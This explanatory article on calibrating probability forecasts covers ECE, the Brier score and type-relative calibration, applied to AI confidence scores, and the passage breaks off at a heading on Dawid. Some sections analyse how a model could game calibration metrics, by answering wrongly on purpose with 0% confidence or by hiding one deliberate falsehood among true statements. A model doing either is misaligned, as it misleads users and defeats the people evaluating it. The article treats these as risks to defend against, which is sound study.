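# Calibration relative to event types: scoring AI probabilities so that uninformative forecasters do not pass

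## What does it mean for stated probabilities to be calibrated?

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events then happen. A forecaster is anything that assigns probabilities to events, such as a meteorologist, a statistical formula, or a chatbot that adds "90% confident" to its answer. A meteorologist is calibrated if it rains on 70 of every 100 days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain, and her other percentages match in the same way. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where older authors often called it reliability, and researchers now apply it widely to AI systems. A known weakness is that a forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every day also counts as calibrated. Researchers have made several related proposals to fix this by requiring calibration separately within different kinds of event.

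### Forecasts, outcomes and the calibration curve

Checking a forecast requires knowing what counts as the event happening. The National Weather Service's *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (2007) defines the event in a "30 percent chance of showers" on Tuesday as at least 0.01 inch of rain at a particular point within a set period, typically 12 hours. When the period ends, anyone with a rain gauge there can record the outcome, by convention as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

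One outcome is weak evidence about a 30% forecast of rain, since the forecast is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of the World Meteorological Organization, therefore advises checking a set of probability forecasts against their outcomes. The base rate is the share of events in the set that happen. If it rained on 73 days out of 365, the base rate of rain was 20%.

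Calibration asks for more than a match with the base rate on average. It sorts the events by the probability the forecaster gave them and compares number with frequency inside each group. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v\,]=v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that the forecaster uses.}$$

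Here $p(x)$ is the forecast for case $x$ and $y$ is its outcome. Because $y$ is either 0 or 1, its average is a frequency, so the formula means that among all events given probability $v$, a share $v$ happens. This is plain calibration, which does not divide events by type. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, call it the "vanilla" definition to distinguish it from the dozens of variants that theorists have since produced.

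Calibration is usually shown with a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes how to draw one for rain forecasts. For each forecast value, we take the days on which the forecast was close to that value, find the proportion on which it rained, and plot that proportion against the forecast. A calibrated forecaster's curve is the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. If it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says "30%", a listener who knows this might do best to treat that forecast as 20%.

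Experienced weather forecasters do well on this test. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American programmes that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities for rain and temperature. Brier (1950) had reported less favourable results in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He compared 85 rain forecasts with what followed and found a relationship between the two, but thought the forecaster ought to adjust his scale.

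Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) provide a recent AI example of a bad curve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, they asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model settled nine of the 87 conjectures that remained after the researchers removed those that were already solved or badly posed.

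| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

All five points lie far below the diagonal. The share solved rises through the first four bands, so the stated numbers were of some use for choosing which conjecture to attack, but they were far too high to use as probabilities. The last band holds a single conjecture, so it provides almost no evidence. The curve has no lower half because the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 0.50 or more.

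### Two scores, worked on ten forecasts

Researchers who compare many forecasters want one number instead of a curve. For AI systems the commonest choice is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It divides the probability scale into bins, takes the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\bar p_b-\bar y_b\,\bigr|$$

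The Brier score, which Brier proposed in the 1950 paper, does without bins. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

For both, 0 is perfect and lower is better. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the modern score. He calculated it for ten actual rain forecasts and got 0.19, which is 0.095 on the scale used here.

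The ten forecasts below, sorted by size, come from the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Each is the probability that an invented stock will end the week higher than it began.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0–0.2 |
| 0.28 | 0 | 0.0784 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 0.4489 | 0.2–0.4 |
| 0.54 | 1 | 0.2116 | 0.4–0.6 |
| 0.54 | 0 | 0.2916 | 0.4–0.6 |
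| 0.60 | 0 | 0.3600 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 0.73 | 1 | 0.0729 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 0.83 | 0 | 0.6889 | 0.8–1 |
| 0.89 | 1 | 0.0121 | 0.8–1 |
| 0.93 | 1 | 0.0049 | 0.8–1 |

The squared errors add up to 2.1774, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.218. Nearly a third of the total comes from one bad miss, the 0.83.

For the ECE, five bins of equal width give these gaps:

| Bin | Forecasts | Mean forecast | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × forecasts |
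|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 2 | 0.305 | 0.500 | 0.195 | 0.39 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.540 | 0.500 | 0.040 | 0.08 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.500 | 0.165 | 0.33 |
| 0.8–1 | 3 | 0.883 | 0.667 | 0.217 | 0.65 |

The last column adds up to 1.54, so the ECE is 0.154. One of the two forecasts of 0.54 was followed by a rise and the other was not. Together they add almost nothing to the ECE, which compares averages, because 0.54 is close to one in two. But they add 0.50 to the sum used to calculate the Brier score, which measures how far each forecast was from what happened.

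The ECE also depends on the bins. The same forecasts score 0.278 with ten bins instead of five, and 0.076 with only one. This is partly because there are so few forecasts, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 200-question test of AI confidence, gives the same warning about its own ECE figures. Small samples can also make the Brier score look too good. The library drew both the forecasts and the outcomes from a random number generator, yet their Brier score of 0.218 is better than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did worse than that on its conjectures, with a Brier score of 0.351 and an ECE of 0.513.

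Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. Statisticians now call a score a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

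### Events in the world and a system's own answers

People ask AI systems for two kinds of probability. One is the probability of an event in the world, such as a bill passing before the summer. All forecasters given the same list of bills, whether pundits or language models, face the same outcomes and the same base rate.

In the other kind, the system answers a question and then estimates the chance that its answer is correct. In ConfidenceBench, for example, the system gives a letter from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 is the right number for a blind guess among four options. The event is "this answer is correct", the outcome is still 1 or 0, and both formulas stay the same. But the base rate is now the system's own accuracy, so two systems that take the same test can have different base rates.

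This matters when comparing systems. On a chart-reading quiz in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), two models stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% for GPT-5.6-sol and 97.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Pro 84.3%. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was therefore off by less than a point and Gemini-3.1-Pro's by more than thirteen, because GPT-5.6-sol read the charts better. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that attaches the same confidence $q$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$ gets an ECE of $|a-q|$. An overconfident model can therefore improve its score by answering more questions correctly, without changing its confidence.

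The more accurate model's 98% serves its users well on that quiz, but the model might not lower that number on a harder one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after training that rewarded it for good calibration. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

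Either kind of probability can be stated as a number or in words. If a system writes "the bill will likely pass," someone has to decide which numbers "likely" stands for before the forecast can be given a Brier score. The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, uses a table in which "slight chance" means 20%, "chance" means 30 to 50%, and "likely" means 60 to 70%. A chatbot's words have no such table unless someone supplies one.

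### Why users want calibrated numbers

A user who sees "80%" beside an answer has to decide how far to rely on it. If the system is calibrated, one in five answers at that level is wrong, and the user can weigh that against the harm a mistake would do. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever $p$ is at least 0.1. If the forecaster is calibrated, someone who has only the forecast can apply this rule directly to the announced probability. But if it rains on one in four of the "5%" days, people who follow the rule will go without an umbrella on days when they should carry one.

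Organisations that run AI systems can use confidence in much the same way, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues list some possibilities: sending hard questions to a stronger model, declining to answer, or calling in a person.

People can learn to correct for an AI that overstates its confidence, at least when it does so consistently. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people, who saw an AI's confidence in its answer to a visual task and judged whether the answer was right. Those given an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the last ten of 50 trials. They had unusual help, though, because they learned after every trial whether the AI had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal deadline may not find out for months.

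### Single events and event types

A forecast is about a single event, such as rain in Louisville next Tuesday. An event type is a class of events that fit a description, such as September days in Louisville, medical questions, or open conjectures in geometric analysis. Only classes have frequencies, so a 41% forecast of rain can't be checked against next Tuesday alone, which will be either wet or dry.

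Any single event also belongs to many classes. The same Tuesday might be a September day, a day after a dry week, and a day for which the forecaster announced a 41% chance of rain. Plain calibration depends only on the last of these classes, the events that received the same probability. As Gopalan and Hu point out, two perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain. Each forecaster groups that day with a different set of days, and it can rain on 60% of the days in one set and 30% of the days in the other.

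A class of days identical to next Tuesday in every relevant respect would settle who was right. Dawid doubted that anyone could pick out such a class in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on its members, and he considered it an advantage of calibration that it needs no "true" probability of rain on a given day. However, the test only checks classes made up of cases to which the forecaster gave the same probability. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease-risk model that is calibrated over the whole population but wrong about patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall error much.

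## How can an uninformative forecaster get a perfect calibration score?

Plain calibration groups cases by the probability the forecaster gave them, so the forecaster controls the grouping. If every case gets the same probability, the test only compares that number with the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate therefore gets an ECE of 0. On some tests, saying "50%" to everything also gets an ECE of 0, as does giving wrong answers on purpose and admitting it. A well-informed forecaster can also use the grouping to hide a falsehood among true statements.

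### Stating the base rate every time

Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. Another announces 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the "50%" days, all of the "100%" days and none of the "0%" days. Only the second forecaster helps someone choose a day for a picnic, but both get the same calibration score. The difference shows up only if someone checks certain days separately, such as the odd-numbered ones. If those are the wet days, it rains on all of them, while the first forecaster still says 50%.

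A forecaster who knows a good deal but makes ordinary mistakes can get a worse calibration score than one who knows nothing. Suppose two forecasters judge the same 1,000 statements, of which 600 are true. Forecaster A assigns a probability of 60% to every statement, while Forecaster B assigns 95% to 600 of them and 5% to the other 400.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Statements | True | Share true | Gap | Gap × share of all statements |
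|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.05 | 400 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

A has the better ECE, at 0 against B's 0.07. But a reader who accepts every statement given a probability of at least 50% would accept all 1,000 from A, including 400 false ones. From B, the same reader would accept 600, including 60 false ones, and miss 60 true ones. A reader who needed to be 80% sure would accept none of A's statements and the same 600 from B. B does have the better Brier score, at 0.11 against A's 0.24. Anyone with the table can also correct B's miscalibration by reading its "95%" as 90% and its "5%" as 15%, which brings its ECE down to 0. No such adjustment helps with A, because its probabilities don't distinguish true statements from false ones.

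A does have to know the base rate, but a forecaster can improve its score without even that. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that forecasters never do worse on ECE, or on the other calibration measures then known, by replacing all their forecasts with their own average forecast. This holds for every possible set of outcomes. For ECE the reason is that errors in different bins cancel when the bins merge:

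$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_b\Bigl|\sum_{i\in b}(p_i-y_i)\Bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\Bigr|$$

The left side is the ordinary ECE, and the right side is the ECE after the replacement. B's forecasts imply 570 true statements in the first group, which is 30 too many, and 20 in the second, which is 40 too few. If B instead gave every statement the average of these forecasts, 59%, the errors would nearly cancel and the ECE would drop from 0.07 to 0.01.

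Small groups make the problem worse. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, the true chances of the events are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and a forecaster knows and reports each one exactly. Almost every forecast is a different number, so if each number forms its own group, each group holds one event. The outcome of that event is 0 or 1, so the gap between forecast and outcome is always at least a third. Someone who says 50% every time gets an ECE that shrinks towards 0 as the sample grows. Wider bins reduce the honest forecaster's disadvantage, but they can't give that forecaster the better score.

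Hartline and colleagues designed a calibration measure that gives the best expected score for stating the true probabilities. It still can't penalize A much, because they require a calibration measure to approach 0 for any calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, and a forecaster who states the base rate is calibrated. The problem comes from the definition of calibration, so a better formula than ECE would not solve it.

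Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain why the definition is so permissive. They study rules for changing one's probabilities after an observation, including rules that group observations together and use only the group an observation falls in. All such rules are guaranteed to be calibrated, even the extreme one that puts every observation in a single group and so ignores what was observed. A weather forecaster can group days by air pressure, by season or all together. She will be calibrated as long as she knows how often it rains in each group, but her listeners learn less when the groups are coarser.

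### Constant confidence in language models

An AI system that rates its own answers can use the same trick by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, note that a constant score equal to accuracy can have an ECE of 0 while being useless for deciding which answers to withhold, and Wang and colleagues cite them for this point. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, make the same observation about a model that always states its average accuracy on a dataset. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine of the 87 geometry conjectures, so it could have cut its ECE on them from 0.513 to 0 by saying 10.3% for each, but it would have lost the rough ordering that made its numbers somewhat useful.

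*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) says that calibration "can be gamed" in this way, and compares four invented confidence estimators for a model that is right half the time. Three of the ECE figures below follow from the estimators' definitions, and the last is the average distance of the random numbers from 0.5.

| Estimator | When the answer is right | When it is wrong | ECE |
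|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilistic oracle | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Noisy base rate | random, 0.25 to 0.75 | random, 0.25 to 0.75 | about 0.125 |

The probabilistic oracle separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet it has the worst ECE of the four, worse even than random numbers. Subramani and colleagues propose scoring estimators by how much a user gains from trusting only the answers above some threshold, as a share of the maximum possible gain. Averaged over all thresholds, this score is 1 for the oracle and 0.75 for the base rate. The base rate scores that high because a user with much more to lose than to gain does fairly well by trusting nothing, and a user with much more to gain does fairly well by trusting everything.

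A more common safeguard is to report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) alongside the ECE. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Any forecaster that always gives the same confidence scores 0.5, as forecaster A does. Forecaster B scores 0.875 when true statements are treated as right answers.

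*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100,000 questions with ten answers each and reports an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83 for a "constant" estimator. Despite its name, this estimator varies between questions, because it gives all ten answers to a question that question's own success rate. Its probabilities reflect exactly how hard each question is, but don't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The estimator that uses a single fixed number is called "prior". It assigns 50% to every answer, and had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50.

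Real models often state nearly constant confidence, though it is usually too high. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The ECE of a model that always gives 100% confidence equals its error rate, so it is high on a hard test and low on an easy one. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE on easy tests.

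In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report measurements that show both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, and then obtained confidence scores in several ways. The last row is a calculation added for comparison.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
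|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement, after training for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the words in those same answers | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| A simple classifier reading the model's internal state | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The model's own statement, after training for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| "63%" every time | 63.0% | 0.00 | 0.50 |

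The first row shows the scores a model would get by always saying 100%. If it always said 63% instead, its ECE would be lower than that of any real method, but its users would be no better at picking out its mistakes. The second and third rows score the same answers, so they are a real-world version of forecasters B and A. The word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better, but their ECE is more than three times as large.

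Training a model for better calibration can also move it towards a constant forecast. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward that Damani and colleagues had designed, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few confidence values it used often, without learning to give lower confidence to its wrong answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for two training methods that reached about the same low ECE in most cases. When labelled examples were scarce, one method had a worse AUROC, probably because its confidence had settled near the model's average accuracy.

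The opposite error is to treat methods with equal ECEs as equally good. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "ECE Equivalence Fallacy". It reports ECEs of 0.036 for a model's stated confidence, 0.043 for a measure of consensus in its behaviour and 0.037 for a signal taken from its internal state, which are too close to rank. But the consensus measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that accuracy differed far more between its high-confidence and low-confidence answers. The ECEs come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.

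### Pairing each statement with its negation

If a test includes every statement together with its negation, a forecaster can get a perfect calibration score without knowing the base rate. Exactly one of "the bill will pass before the summer" and "the bill will not pass before the summer" is true, so half of the list is true whatever happens, and someone who says 50% to everything has an ECE of 0. Adding negations to the 1,000 statements that A and B judged would give 2,000 statements, made up of 600 true originals, 400 true negations and 1,000 falsehoods. The two forecasts in each pair add up to 100%, so the forecaster would also pass a check for contradictions.

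Test designers can have good reasons to create a test on which an uninformative forecaster is perfectly calibrated. For each multiple-choice question, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) asked models separately whether the correct answer and a randomly chosen wrong answer were true. This balance stops a model from looking accurate by always answering "true", but it also makes a constant forecast of 50% perfectly calibrated. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was quite well calibrated on the test, and the ECE alone would not distinguish its result from that of a forecaster who always says 50%. A calibration curve would, because the constant forecast produces a single point in the middle of the diagonal.

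The same thing happens with other proportions of true statements. If a designer turns each four-option question into four separate statements, one of which is true, a forecaster that answers 25% every time is perfectly calibrated. In each case, the user gets the same probability for a claim and its rivals, so the forecast gives no reason to favour any of them.

### Answering wrongly on purpose

A system that rates its own answers controls the event it is forecasting, unlike a meteorologist predicting rain. It can give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. If it does so every time, its accuracy and confidence are both zero, so its ECE and Brier score are both a perfect 0.

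A model trained only for calibration has the most to gain from deliberately giving wrong answers when questions are hard. If its best answer has a 30% chance of being right and it reports 30% confidence, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is clearly wrong, such as "banana", and reports 0% confidence, its penalty is 0. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models trained only for calibration may learn to do this, and Finlay and colleagues keep a separate reward for accuracy for the same reason. Both groups describe this as a risk and did not observe it.

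Damani and colleagues' solution is to give one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. The honest answer in the example then earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average, and "banana" earns 0. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right, stated honestly, earns

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The choice of penalty matters. With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the expected penalty for the honest answer is about 0.61, which leaves it with −0.31. "Banana" would win again.

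A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence still informs the user on a yes-or-no question, because it reveals the right answer, and only a system that knows the right answer can reliably give the wrong one. On an open-ended question, any system can be wrong on purpose, and the user learns almost nothing. A selective version is harder to spot. A system could answer the questions it is sure of with 100% confidence and answer "banana" with 0% confidence to all the rest. If it is right about the first group, its ECE, Brier score and AUROC are all perfect, and only its accuracy shows how many questions it gave up on.

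### Hiding a falsehood among true statements

The tricks so far work for forecasters who know little or nothing. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) describes one for a forecaster who knows the truth and wants to mislead. The paper proposes standards of truthfulness for AI systems and suggests calibration as one property to test, but a footnote explains why calibration alone wouldn't be enough. A system could assign 90% to each of nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. Nine of the ten are true, so the system is perfectly calibrated.

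The user ends up slightly too doubtful about nine statements and badly wrong about the tenth. The system can also choose which falsehood to include, so the nine true statements might be about capital cities and the false one about whether a drug is safe to take with alcohol. Evans and colleagues compare this to a person who is scrupulously truthful to win trust and then lies once when the stakes are high.

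Even without the adjustment to 90%, one lie would barely affect the score. A system that assigns 100% to 999 true statements and one false one has an ECE of 0.001. Lowering the probability to 90% for the false statement and nine of the true ones reduces the ECE to zero. Evans and colleagues therefore want calibration to accompany a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Giving 90% to an obvious falsehood would break that rule however many true statements surrounded it, but enforcing the rule requires someone to judge statements one at a time. Checking calibration separately by subject would expose this lie with less work, since the only medical statement on the list received 90% and was false.

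## What is calibration relative to event types, and which trivial forecasters does it catch?

Type-relative calibration requires a forecaster's probabilities to match the observed frequencies within each type of event on a stated list. If the types are medical questions and legal questions, then among answers given 70% confidence, 70% of the medical ones and 70% of the legal ones must be right. A forecaster who always states the overall base rate fails this test if some types of event happen more often than others, but passes if they all happen equally often. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen and the statistician Philip Dawid each developed a version of the idea in the early 1980s.

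### The definition and a weaker variant

Plain calibration puts all the events that received probability $v$ into one group. Type-relative calibration splits each of those groups by type and requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x)=v,\; x\in T\,]=v \quad \text{for every type } T \text{ on the list and every value } v \text{ used within } T.$$

Among the events of type $T$ that received probability $v$, a share $v$ must happen. If every event belongs to exactly one type, a forecaster who meets this condition is also calibrated overall, because merging groups that are each 70% true gives a group that is 70% true. The reverse doesn't hold, since too many true statements in one type can make up for too few in another. Types can overlap, as "medical questions" and "questions in French" do. Machine-learning researchers study that case under the name multicalibration.

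A weaker condition asks only that the average forecast within each type match the frequency:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)\mid x\in T\,]=\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid x\in T\,] \quad \text{for every type } T \text{ on the list.}$$

A forecaster can be calibrated relative to an event type and still be badly wrong. Suppose a type contains 500 statements, of which 150 are true. A forecaster assigns 100% to 150 of the false statements and 0% to everything else. Its average forecast is 30%, which matches the share of true statements. But every statement it gave 100% is false, and 43% of the statements it gave 0% are true.

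The weaker condition takes less data to check because it needs only one comparison per type. It is also just as good at exposing a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, because the two conditions are equivalent for such a forecaster.

### Splitting the 1,000 statements

Forecaster A gave 60% to each of 1,000 statements, of which 600 were true. Suppose that 500 of the statements answer easy questions and 90% of them are true, while the other 500 answer hard questions and 30% are true. Forecaster B gave 95% to 600 statements and 5% to the other 400. B's mistakes could divide between the easy and hard questions in many ways, and the table shows one that fits B's earlier totals.

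| Forecaster | Type | Stated probability | Statements | True | Share true | Gap | Gap × share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 0.60 | 500 | 450 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.1500 |
| A | Hard | 0.60 | 500 | 150 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.1500 |
| B | Easy | 0.95 | 450 | 420 | 0.933 | 0.017 | 0.0075 |
| B | Easy | 0.05 | 50 | 30 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.0275 |
| B | Hard | 0.95 | 150 | 120 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.0225 |
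| B | Hard | 0.05 | 350 | 30 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.0125 |

The last column sums to each forecaster's ECE within types. A's rises from 0 to 0.30, while B's stays at 0.07, so B now scores much better. A's forecasts implied 300 true statements in each half, which was 150 too few among the easy statements and 150 too many among the hard ones. These errors cancelled when the halves were pooled. B's "95%" was too high in both halves and its "5%" was too low in both, so pooling cancelled none of its errors.

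The ranking also depends on how one combines the gaps. Van Fraassen used the largest gap instead of the average. By that measure A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.55. B's score comes from the 50 easy statements, a twentieth of the list, to which it gave a probability of only 5%. The largest gap is the safer measure for someone who must avoid a serious error on any group, but it gives little information about how the forecaster does on most statements.

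### When a constant forecast still passes

The size of A's error follows from the base rates alone. Let type $T$ make up a share $w_T$ of the events and have base rate $b_T$, and let $b$ be the overall base rate. If each event belongs to one type, a forecaster who always says $b$ has a within-type ECE of

$$\sum_T w_T\,\lvert b_T-b\rvert .$$

This is the average distance of the types' base rates from the overall rate, so it is 0 only if every type has the same base rate. If someone split the 1,000 statements by whether they contain an even number of letters, about 60% of each group would probably be true, and A would pass again.

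With two types, one of which makes up a share $w$ of the events, the formula becomes $2w(1-w)\lvert b_1-b_2\rvert$. When the types are equally common, this is half the difference between their base rates, which gives A's 0.30. A rare type has little effect on the average. If only 5% of the statements were hard, the overall base rate would be 87%. A forecaster who always said 87% would be 57 points too high on the hard statements, but its within-type ECE would be only 0.057. It could reduce that to 0.03 by always saying 90%, although it would then be slightly miscalibrated overall. Reporting the gap for each type separately keeps the average from hiding the error on hard statements.

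The same reasoning applies to a list that contains every statement and its negation, on which a forecaster can say 50% to everything and be calibrated. The forecaster remains calibrated when the list is divided by subject, because a statement and its negation have the same subject, so exactly half of the statements on each subject are true. Separating the original statements from their negations does expose the forecaster in the running example, where 60% of the originals and 40% of the negations are true, so it is off by 10 points on each group.

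A system that deliberately answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence passes under any list of types, because its confidence is accurate within every type. A forecaster that gives 90% to every easy statement and 30% to every hard one also passes, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two easy statements or any two hard ones.

### Van Fraassen's test for each kind of question

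*Calibration* (van Fraassen, 1983) includes the condition that frequencies should match probabilities within each class as well as at each stated value. Van Fraassen wanted to explain in terms of frequencies why a person's probabilities should obey the laws of probability. The usual explanation is that someone who breaks those laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

He imagines a forecaster who answers the same three questions on each of 100 days:

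| Question | Probability stated each day | Share of days on which the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 30% | 0% |
| Will it rain or snow? | 50% | 50% |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 30% | 60% |

The forecaster said 30% on 200 occasions, and the event happened on 60 of them, so its plain calibration is perfect. Yet the forecasts are absurd, because they give "rain, snow or hail" a lower probability than "rain or snow", even though any day with rain or snow is also a day with rain, snow or hail. Van Fraassen therefore requires forecasts to match observed frequencies separately for each attribute, where an attribute is what the question asks about, such as rain. By that standard, the forecaster is off by 30 percentage points on both questions it answered with 30%.

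Van Fraassen's types are kinds of question, which makes his condition less demanding than it may look. A forecaster that only answers "Will it rain?" can pass by stating the long-run frequency of rain every day, because all its forecasts concern the same attribute. Catching it requires also dividing the days, for example by season. Van Fraassen knew that calibration leaves out informativeness. He treated the two as separate aims and remarked that using one reference class for every question "would rob our judgments of all informative content".

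Van Fraassen also had to deal with very small groups. If someone answers a single question, the frequency can only be 0 or 1, so no probability in between could be calibrated. He therefore asked whether the forecasts could come as close as we like to calibration if we added enough similar cases.

The added cases have to be similar, or they can hide a mistake. Suppose someone gives a probability of one sixth to rain today and also one sixth to no rain. She also gives one sixth to rolling a one on each of 1,000 throws of a fair die. About a sixth of these 1,002 events will happen, so her calibration over the whole set looks good, although her two forecasts about rain contradict each other. Van Fraassen therefore allows adding only cases where she would give the same probabilities for the same questions, which here means more days with one sixth for rain and one sixth for no rain. The frequencies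 of rain and no rain always add up to 1, but her probabilities add up to one third, so at least one of them must be wrong by a third or more, however many days we add.

Van Fraassen proved that a person's probabilities can come arbitrarily close to calibration in this sense if and only if they obey the laws of probability. The result concerns what could happen, so we can't use it to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Someone who gives every day a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain meets the requirement, whatever the weather.

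### Caie's objection

The philosopher Michael Caie has criticised van Fraassen's argument. According to Mahtani's *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, a summary of Caie's paper, the idea behind the argument is that a person's credence (degree of belief) in claims of a particular type should match the share of those claims that are true. Someone who has a credence of one quarter that each card in a pack is a diamond is calibrated over those 52 claims. Someone who has thought about only one card isn't calibrated, but she would be if we added the other 51 cards and she had the same credence in each.

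Caie's counterexample is a sentence about a person called Annie that is true exactly when her credence in its truth is below 50%. If her credence is below 50%, the sentence is true, and so is every similar sentence we might add, so the frequency is 100%. If her credence is 50% or more, all of the sentences are false and the frequency is 0%. No credence can match the frequency, so under van Fraassen's principle Annie would be irrational to have any credence in the sentence.

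Mahtani suggests judging Annie's credences by whether they could match the frequencies if they weren't hers. In a reply to the post, Caie agreed this was the best way to rescue the argument but doubted that we should care about it. He suggested that a frequentist should instead say Annie ought to get as close to the frequencies as she can, even though this will sometimes mean breaking the laws of probability.

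### Dawid's selection rules

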